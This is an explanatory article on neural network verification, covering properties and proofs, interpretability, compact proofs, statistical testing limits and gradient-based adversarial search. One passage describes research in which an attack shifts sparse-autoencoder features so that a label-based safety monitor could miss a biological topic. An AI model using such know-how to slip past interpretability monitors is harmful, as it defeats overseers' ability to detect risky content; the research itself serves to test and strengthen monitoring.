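# Automated reasoning for neural network verification, and the limits of manual checking and testing

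## Trained networks, properties and the argument for automated checking

Neural network verification uses automated proof to establish that a trained neural network has a stated property on every input in a stated set. If the property is false, a successful check finds an input that violates it. The field grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving hardware and software correct. It has had an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem".

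People can check a neural network by looking inside it and trying to understand it, or by running it on many inputs and watching for mistakes. Both methods are older than proof. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, gave a compact argument for preferring proof, but critics dispute nearly every step of it.

### What a trained network is

A feed-forward network is a function that takes in numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, passes them through layers of units called neurons, and outputs other numbers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification research deals mostly with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged ("on") and turns a negative one into zero ("off"). The smallest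 example in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) has one input and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −4 gives 0.

A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the result is a trained network. It is as definite as any other program, but its individual weights have no meaning that a programmer intended.

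Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, shows the difference with two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs a and b, three ReLUs and one output. The first has tidy weights:

output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b)

The last two terms always add up to b, so the network computes the larger of a and b, and a reader can confirm this in a minute. The second has weights of the untidy sort that training tends to leave:

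output = 0.24 · max(0, 0.33a + 0.2b) + 0.84 · max(0, −0.1a + 1.13b) + 0.97 · max(0, 1.03a − 1.03b) + 0.07

Bollig reports that the network outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It seems to return roughly the larger number. It is hard to tell from the formula whether it always does, and this network has nine weights, while a modern one has millions.

### Properties, counterexamples and proofs

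To check a network, someone first has to say what it should do. In this field a property has two parts: a precondition, which picks out the inputs that matter, and a postcondition, which the outputs must then satisfy. Take a network that reads traffic signs, and one photograph of a stop sign. The precondition admits every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than some small amount. The postcondition requires the score for "stop" to exceed the score for every other sign. Researchers call this local robustness, and it is the property they have studied most. Written generally, for a network f:

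for all x, pre(x) implies post(f(x))

A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Some useful properties need a longer formula. Bollig's example of fairness in lending compares two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender, so the formula must include the network twice. Leofante and colleagues also list equivalence, which requires the outputs of two networks to agree, for instance when a small network is meant to replace a large one.

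Bollig's untidy network is small enough to illustrate the difference between testing and proof. Suppose the precondition is that a and b both lie between 0 and 10. The larger of the two cannot exceed 10, so a postcondition requiring an output of at most 10.5 allows some slack. Both results quoted above satisfy this postcondition, but the input (10, 0) violates it, with an output of 10.853. The failing inputs fill a small triangle in one corner of the square of allowed inputs, about 0.06% of its area, and a thousand tests at random points would more likely than not miss it.

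Testing alone cannot prove that the network stays within a relaxed limit of 11, because the square contains infinitely many points, but a short argument can. Each ReLU's graph bends only upwards, and all three enter the output with positive weights, so the output bends only upwards too. Such a function reaches its highest value over a square at a corner. The four corners give 0.07, 10.042, 9.994 and 10.853, so no allowed input produces more than 11. Running the network at the corners is only testing, but the argument about shape extends the result to every other point.

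This shortcut doesn't work for larger networks, which mix positive and negative weights, but they are still piecewise linear. In the three-ReLU network, the input (10, 0) turns the first and third ReLUs on and the second off. This combination of on and off ReLUs is called an activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is linear, and for this pattern it reduces to 1.0783a − 0.9511b + 0.07. Linear formulas are easy to reason about, but there can be too many of them, since three ReLUs allow at most eight patterns and n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ.

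A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove that the network has the property. Many verifiers rely on a solver, a general program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, judge verifiers by two standards. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many tools give up completeness for speed. For example, a fast method might bound each of the three ReLUs in Bollig's network separately and add up the worst cases, which gives an upper limit of 20.825. That limit is correct, so the method is sound. But it assumes that all three ReLUs peak together, which no single input can cause, so the method must answer "unknown" when asked whether 11 is also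 an upper limit.

Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, held that program testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) made the same point about machine learning in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist. An engineer who has to guarantee security wants to know that at most n exist, which more testing of the same kind does not show.

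### Why the question came back

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013, usually cited as 2014) showed that networks that did well on held-out examples could misclassify images almost identical to ones they classified correctly. Until then, this gap had looked tolerable because such networks seemed to behave sensibly between the tested examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimisation routine. This worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. With AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they got a set of ordinary pictures classified as "ostrich" through changes that a viewer could hardly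 see. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

Random noise would not have exposed the problem. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with distortions of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. The failures lay in small regions close to the original images, like the triangle in the corner of the square, and only a directed search found them. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so it was hard to attribute the failures to one unlucky training run.

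Leofante and colleagues credit these findings with reviving an interest in guarantees that had begun in aviation. In *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, Zakrzewski (2001) considered a network that replaces a large look-up table in flight software. His method measures the network's error at the points of a regular grid, then uses the maximum rates of change of the network and the table to bound the error between those points. If the error on the grid is at most e, every input lies within d of a grid point, and the network and the table change at rates of at most K and L, then the error is provably at most e + (K + L)d for all of the infinitely many inputs.

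The number of runs the method needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten grid points per input, three inputs take a thousand runs and ten inputs take ten billion. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, acknowledged that this growth confined the method to problems with few inputs. The method also needs the table, which gives the right answer for every input in advance, and no such table exists for a photograph classifier. Leofante and colleagues accept the 2001 paper as the first analytical approach but credit the first automated verification to a 2010 tool by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey.

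### The argument of 2018

The case that Leofante and colleagues make for automated reasoning takes up one paragraph of their introduction. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. Networks are complex, so people are unlikely to be able to check and correct them by hand.
2. The empirical remedies have proved unreliable. Adversarial training tries to make networks more robust, but existing methods lack thorough evaluation and often fail even to detect adversarial examples.
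3. Automated reasoning tools can be applied to networks "out of the box" to verify properties such as robustness, safety and equivalence.
4. The difficulty then moves to the cost of computation, and to scaling up to networks of a useful size.

The first step is a judgement, and the survey gives no experimental evidence for it. It also covers both checking and correcting, while the third step covers only checking. If a verifier returns (10, 0) as a counterexample, it shows that Bollig's network is wrong at that input, but not which of the nine weights to change.

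The second step conflates two defences, adversarial training and detection. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this practical by reducing the computation required. Detection tries to identify doctored inputs without changing the network. The survey cites a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, which is evidence mainly about detection. Adversarial training has withstood attacks better. *GRAPE* (2026), in its review of the research, reports that adversarial training substantially improves measured robustness, but that the training is unstable and requires heavy computation.

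Robustness measurements cover only the attacks that were tried. According to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), defences tend to counter particular attacks and seldom resist others, so each new defence leads to a new attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, consider even robustness to small pixel changes largely unsolved after a decade of work. The second step therefore holds only in the narrower form that adversarial training helps but gives no guarantee.

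The fourth step is a concession that still holds. NIST, the US standards institute, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports the institute's view that the high cost of formal verification has kept it from wide use.

The phrase "out of the box" in the third step has two readings. It could mean that the tool is unchanged, so an engineer translates the network into constraints and gives them to a solver built for other purposes. It could also mean that the network is unchanged, so the verifier takes it exactly as training left it, with no retraining or simplification. Either claim can be true without the other, since a specialised verifier might handle an unchanged network, and an ordinary solver might handle only a network that someone had shrunk first.

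The context favours the second reading, because the sentence contrasts the approach with adversarial training, which alters the network. The wording favours the first, although the same survey later reports that off-the-shelf tools hardly scale to modern networks. Usage has since shifted, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses "off-the-shelf" for verifiers that are built specially for neural networks and that a user can run without modifying them. Evidence for one reading of the 2018 argument does little to support the other, so anyone who cites it should say which claim they are defending.

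### The rival views

There are four objections to the argument, each to a different part of it. Some researchers reject the first step because they think people can learn to read trained networks, using tools that trace which internal parts produce which behaviour. They think this understanding would let people catch faults nobody had thought to write down as a property.

Others defend testing, either as good enough for most purposes or as the only method that works on full-size networks. Goodfellow and Papernot wanted proofs, but they conceded in 2017 that "so far we only know how to test". They added that networks at the time failed so easily that testing on unusual inputs was enough to expose their flaws.

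A third group objects to training a network first and proving its properties afterwards. Dijkstra had made the same complaint about ordinary software. He argued that a programmer should let the program and its proof "grow hand in hand", because a proof attempted afterwards is only an extra burden. For networks, this means training them from the start so that a verifier can handle them. Leofante and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. Their survey closes by asking for networks that remain effective and are feasible to verify, which is hard to reconcile with accepting networks however they were trained.

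The last objection is that the property to be verified can be hard to define. A verifier needs a precise postcondition, and Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly; if anyone could, there would be little need to train a network to do it. He proposes verifying narrower properties, such as robustness. Rando and colleagues consider language models a harder case, because developers want to rule out "harmful" responses, a term with no formal definition, and attackers can type anything.

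## Checking a network by reading it

People usually catch mistakes in software by reading it line by line. Variables have names, comments explain what the code is meant to do, and functions divide it into parts that a reviewer can check separately. A mistake is usually in a particular line. Leofante and colleagues thought that people were unlikely to catch mistakes in a neural network this way. They attributed this to complexity, but there are more specific reasons.

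Even Bollig's untidy three-ReLU network lacks all of these aids. It should return roughly the larger of a and b, but at (10, 0) it outputs 10.853, above the limit of 10.5. The third ReLU contributes 9.991 of that, the first contributes 0.792, and the bias adds 0.07. A reviewer might blame the first ReLU, since without it the output would be 10.061, which is within the limit. But at (10, 10) the same ReLU contributes 1.272, and removing it would lower the output from 9.994 to 8.722, which is too low. A reviewer therefore couldn't mark any single weight as the error.

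Larger networks have the same problem to a greater degree. Training spreads one behaviour over many weights, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition, a common hypothesis about the cause, in which an ordinary network approximates a much larger and tidier one and packs the larger network's concepts into too few neurons.

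Proofs written by people have the same problem. In an interactive theorem prover, a person writes a proof and the computer checks each step. Such proofs normally follow the structure of the program, with a separate result for each function. In *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) call this approach infeasible for a network, because networks are massive and have "no semantically meaningful subcomponents".

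### How long reading would take

Reading every weight in a network is more feasible than its size suggests. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that became a standard test for verifiers have five inputs, six layers of fifty ReLUs and five outputs, for a total of 13,000 weights. At one weight per second, a reader would finish in under four hours. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million weights and would take one person more than four years without a break. If fifty people were reading at all times, in shifts, it would take about a month.

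At the end of the month they still wouldn't know what the network does, because its behaviour depends on which ReLUs are on together. The 300 ReLUs of a collision-avoidance network have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula, though most can never occur. The network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty flat boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million regions, so each layer multiplies the number of possible patterns by at most 2.4 million. This limits the total for six layers to about 2 × 10³⁸. Checking that many patterns at one per second would take more than 10³⁰ years.

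These numbers rule out checking every case individually, but people rarely check software that way. A routine that sorts 64 numbers may receive them in about 10⁸⁹ orders, and a programmer can still prove in a page that it always works, because one argument covers every order. The number of cases doesn't determine whether anyone can find such an argument for a trained network.

### The case for understanding

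Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a network compute. Its supporters hold that a network that does a task well has learned a procedure for it, and that researchers can recover this procedure from the weights, much as an engineer can reconstruct a program's logic from its compiled code. Anyone who knows the procedure can predict where the network will fail, even on inputs nobody thought to test.

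An early success involved InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curved edges. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes how the team worked out the algorithm behind these neurons and then rebuilt it, setting the weights by hand instead of training them. The artificial neurons responded much like the learned ones to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations. This is a demanding test of understanding, since a wrong theory would be unlikely to produce working weights. However, it covered only one family of neurons, and the artificial version worked less well with colours and textures.

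In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the whole of a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles using standard trigonometric identities, and gets the answer from the combined angle. Nobody had programmed this method. The network still worked when the researchers deleted components that were irrelevant according to their explanation.

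Both results took a lot of work on a small target. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to make networks easier to read by changing how they are trained. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, this left about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other part stayed frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

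One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, then carries that information to where the quotation ends. Deleting these nodes ruined the model's performance on the task, while deleting everything else left it nearly intact.

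Another task better supports the claim that reading a network can expose its faults. The model has to decide whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list sits inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A reader who knows this can predict two errors, and the model made both. A very long list dilutes the average, which led the model to close a nested list with a single bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, which led it to close a list that wasn't nested with two. The long lists also caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had read.

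A verifier could have found these failures only if someone had first asked about long lists or stray brackets. But the researchers had chosen the task, so they knew which behaviour to examine, though not what was wrong with it.

Each of the three circuits that the team interpreted in detail took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team had picked these three for their apparent simplicity. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues accept that their method cannot produce or fully explain a leading model. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. A sparse model is also a different network from the dense one that a company would use. The team began to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their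 internal states. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark then changed which mark the dense model predicted.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many weights could be given something like a code comment. They set each sampled weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

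On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao's sparse model and 9.6% in a second sparse model reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. In the dense model with the lowest score, 12% of weights had passed on the text the language model used to write the rules, so nearly all of the apparent explanations for that model failed to generalise. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The complaint that weights have no names or comments is therefore still close to literally true for dense networks.

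### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network is a hypothesis that researchers normally test on examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to construct proofs. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can run them all. Doing so proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the proof is very long, and every additional number in the input would make it at least 64 times longer.

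To shorten the proof, the researchers first had to understand the models. Each has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the head copies it to the output. The other parts of the model contribute very little.

With this explanation, one calculation can cover many inputs. For example, the researchers proved that a mixture of smaller numbers cannot make the model give a wrong answer if none of those numbers would do so alone. They then needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Some treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume that the most harmful one is always present. The team devised 102 proof strategies, and the table compares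 four of them.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, and so weaker guarantees, even though the models themselves were equally accurate. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely, meaning those whose attention depended on little besides the size of each number. Gross and colleagues conclude that a more faithful understanding produces tighter bounds, although they describe the evidence as suggestive.

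A major advantage of this method over ordinary interpretability is that a mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee, never a false one. The researchers proved that their calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type, even if the explanation is wrong. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations from other methods. An explanation scores well if it yields a tight bound from a short proof, so it has to be both accurate and simple.

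The details that the explanation leaves out make it hard to prove a useful guarantee. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. Each table fits a simple description with a small error, and in the real model these errors largely do not accumulate. But a proof that describes each table separately has to allow for the worst combination of errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee worthless. The limit of 20.825 for Bollig's network was too high for the same reason, since it was calculated as if three ReLUs peaked together. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, the problem will get worse in networks deeper than their one-layer models.

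### Checking the explanations of larger models

Researchers who study full-size language models usually train a second network to imitate one layer of the model in a form that is easier to read, and read that instead of the model's weights. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's internal state from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, the state at each word is 768 numbers and the autoencoder has 24,576 features. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. The labels are informative about GPT-2 only if the autoencoder imitates the layer closely.

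Two papers from September 2026 apply verification to this sort of explanation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how much the imitation can differ from the real layer when a sentence is reworded. They made paraphrases of each of 200 test sentences, for instance by swapping in synonyms. At every layer, they recorded the range of each internal number across the paraphrases, and these ranges define a box of possible states. A verifier then computed an upper limit on the difference between layer and imitation over the whole box, and an attack searched the box for the largest difference it could find. The true maximum lies between the two results.

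In one of GPT-2's early layers, the verifier typically proved that no number in the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by more than 1. In later layers, the proven error bounds were much larger. The errors found by attack also grew, so the trend is not just a product of cautious bounds. Ladner and Althoff argue that the reconstructions of the later layers are too inaccurate to support meaningful interpretation.

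They illustrate a possible consequence with a sentence about using laboratory equipment to "culture" a sample, which they gave to Gemma 2, a larger model from Google. Before the attack, four of the eight most active features had biological labels, such as mould growth and cell processes. The attack found a state inside the box where all four dropped out of the top eight, so a safety monitor that relied on the labels could have missed the subject. But the attack could choose any state in the box, and there may be no actual sentence that produces this one.

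Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that interpretability must fail. Its guarantees hold only within boxes built separately at each layer from a sample of paraphrases, and other paraphrases may fall outside them. The guarantees also cover only the accuracy of the imitation, not of the labels. Some of the instability comes from GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. Retraining can also improve the imitations. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the training objective, the proven limit on its error fell by about 90%, though only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 across the box.

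Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined GPT-2's own attention heads instead of an imitation. An earlier study had identified two heads in the first layer that look back to a previous occurrence of the same name. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences containing a repeated name. For each sentence, they tried to prove that a head would keep its main focus on the same word under any sufficiently small change to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. At the smallest size of change, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on only one for the other. At four times that size, they succeeded on none for either head. They present the contrast as something that ordinary inspection misses, but there was already a hint of it in the weaker head's behaviour without any changes, which matched the earlier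 description on only 36 of the 60 sentences.

They also tried to certify GPT-2's choice of next word on 50 inputs, and succeeded on 49, 46 and 20 of them at the three sizes of change they tested. Even the two larger sizes are only between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so none of the results covers replacing even one word with another.

The certificates may also fall short of proofs. Beyond the first layer, the method needs a limit on how much the model departs from a linear approximation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that limit from random samples and multiply it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, two certified inputs failed under attack, so the team raised the factor to 2. No certified next-word prediction has failed since, but a verifier that depends on sampling is not strictly sound. A proven limit exists, but on a small test model it was at least 75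 times larger than the estimate, which suggests that far fewer inputs would pass if the team used it.

One set of results for the first layer is harder to explain. The team tested 480 cases for whether a head keeps a minimum share of its attention on chosen words. They certified 95.4% of the cases, but only 89.0% survived attack. At least 31 cases must therefore have been certified and also failed, which cannot happen if the method is sound. Unless the two percentages measure different things, the method or the code has an error.

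### What people can still do by hand

The 2018 judgement mostly holds for dense networks of useful size. Nobody has read one well enough to vouch for its behaviour, and the usual substitute, reading an imitation of the network, adds errors of its own. The judgement is too strong for small networks and for networks trained to be legible, since people found a real fault, the bracket-counting one, by reading.

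A reader can find a fault with one good insight, but a guarantee has to cover every case, and reading has not produced a guarantee even for the simplest circuits. Gao's team say they are confident of how their model closes quotations, but only for the kind of text in their task, and they checked the explanation by experiment. The guarantees for the number-comparing models came from computation, and people reduced the amount needed by understanding the models first. So far, combining reading with proof has succeeded only on models small enough for a computer to check without a reader's help.

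People can also contribute without reading the weights at all. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car that a small network steers along a road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to either side of the centre, the sensor that reports the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A person can prove in an interactive theorem prover that the car never leaves the road, provided that the network has one property. If x and y are the current and previous sensor readings, and both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output must satisfy

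|output + 2x − y| < 1.25

An automated verifier checks this property, and the person reasons about the car, the wind and the road, which have meanings a person can understand. The written proof holds for any controller with the property, so if engineers retrain the network, they only have to rerun the verifier.

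## Checking a network by testing it

Testing requires only running the network, not inspecting its weights, so it works on networks of any size. It also checks the system that people will use, including the hardware, the rounding errors and the surrounding software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a proof covers only a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real product and environment. Testers also don't need a formula for correct behaviour, since anyone can look at a photograph and judge whether "cat" is the right answer.

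Passed tests also support a limited kind of guarantee. Suppose a network passes n independent tests, and let p be its true failure rate. It passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, an unbroken run of passes is unlikely. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

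The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 1,000 passes the limit is 0.3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the guarantee is equally good for networks of any size. In Bollig's three-ReLU network, where the failing inputs fill about 0.06% of the square, about 5,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one failing input.

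### Very rare failures

A limit of 0.03% is more than enough for an app that identifies garden plants. Civil aviation has a much stricter requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

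By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support this claim. Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. On average, testers would wait over a million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

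Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of running for another ten hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. A 50% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. A tester who already strongly believes the system is reliable needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In one example, 1,000 hours of testing supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the tester more or less believed that figure already.

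A small network can run much faster than real time, so this much testing is less hopeless than it looks. A flight-control system handles about ten inputs per second, so one failure in 10⁹ hours is about one in 4 × 10¹³ inputs, and the 3/n rule requires roughly 10¹⁴ passes. At 10,000 inputs per second each, a thousand computers could finish in about four months. Supplying a hundred trillion realistic inputs and knowing the right answer to each is harder. Butler and Finelli observe that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it, and few networks come with a table of right answers like Zakrzewski's.

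Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

### What the limit assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert results between environments. If a traffic-sign reader passes 10,000 tests in summer, that doesn't show that its failure rate in snow is below 0.03%. The tests must also be independent, so 10,000 frames from one drive down one street are closer to one test than to 10,000.

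The network must stay the same too. If engineers retrain it after a failed test, every weight may change, and the earlier passes came from a network that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini likewise point out that ordinary repairs can introduce new faults. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures.

Finally, the rule assumes that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. The 0.06% failure rate for Bollig's network applies when users pick a and b at random. Someone who wants the network to exceed its limit can enter (10, 0) every time and raise the rate to 100%. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast in real classifiers when they compared random noise with calculated distortions. To find such failures, testers have to search as an attacker would.

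### Searching with gradients

The search uses the same calculus as training. For any input, a computer can calculate the gradient, a list of how the network's error would respond to a small change in each input number. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the error, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it.

The fast gradient method, from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this many times within a fixed range, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, explain. If x is the original image and ε is the largest allowed change to any pixel, each step is

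xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + s · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, and s is the step size. The sign function reduces the gradient at each pixel to its direction, +1 or −1. The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its value in x and within the range of valid pixel values.

Bollig's network shows both the power and the weakness of this method. The tester wants an output above 10.5, so the output replaces L. Both a and b can range from 0 to 10, and the step size can be 1. At (3, 2) the gradient is about (0.994, −0.002), so the first step raises a and lowers b, giving (4, 1). The second step leads to (5, 0), and the next five follow the edge to (10, 0). The output there is 10.853, so the method has found a counterexample in seven steps.

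At (4, 9) the gradient is about (−0.005, 0.997), and the search goes the other way. It stops at (0, 10), where the output is 10.042, because every small move within the square would lower the output. A tester who tried only this starting point would wrongly conclude that the limit of 10.5 holds.

In this network, a search reaches the failure from every starting point where a is greater than b, and from none where b is greater than a. A search from a random point therefore succeeds half the time, while a single random test succeeds about once in 1,650 attempts. Ten such searches would all miss about once in a thousand times. But this calculation requires knowing where every starting point leads, which nobody does for a large network. A failure can also lie in a spike so narrow that the gradient elsewhere contains no sign of it.

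For this reason, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats the result of an attack as an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. A stronger attack can lower this limit, but cannot show how much lower the true robust accuracy is. The difference has often been large. According to Carlini and colleagues, new attacks soon defeated over half of the defences in papers accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

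### Measuring coverage

Programmers also judge whether they have tested enough by measuring coverage, the share of the program's code that has run at least once during testing. Low coverage is a warning because the code that never ran could contain errors the tests missed.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because every input runs the same few lines of code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input often ran 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

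The testing tool DeepXplore reduces the need for people to judge a network's outputs. It takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to look for inputs on which they disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. It also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. On 15 networks, it found thousands of errors, on average one per second on a laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

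When two systems disagree, that is good evidence of a fault, but their agreement is only weak evidence that both are correct. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Neural networks have the same problem. Szegedy and colleagues showed that several networks misclassified the same altered images.

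High neuron coverage is weak evidence too. In Bollig's network, the input (3, 2) turns on all three ReLUs, so one passed test gives 100% coverage with a threshold of zero. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, note that a few training examples can achieve the same in larger networks. They propose stricter criteria, modelled on a coverage standard for the most critical avionics software. For a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, one criterion requires two tests between which the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron also switches. This checks that the first neuron can affect the second by itself.

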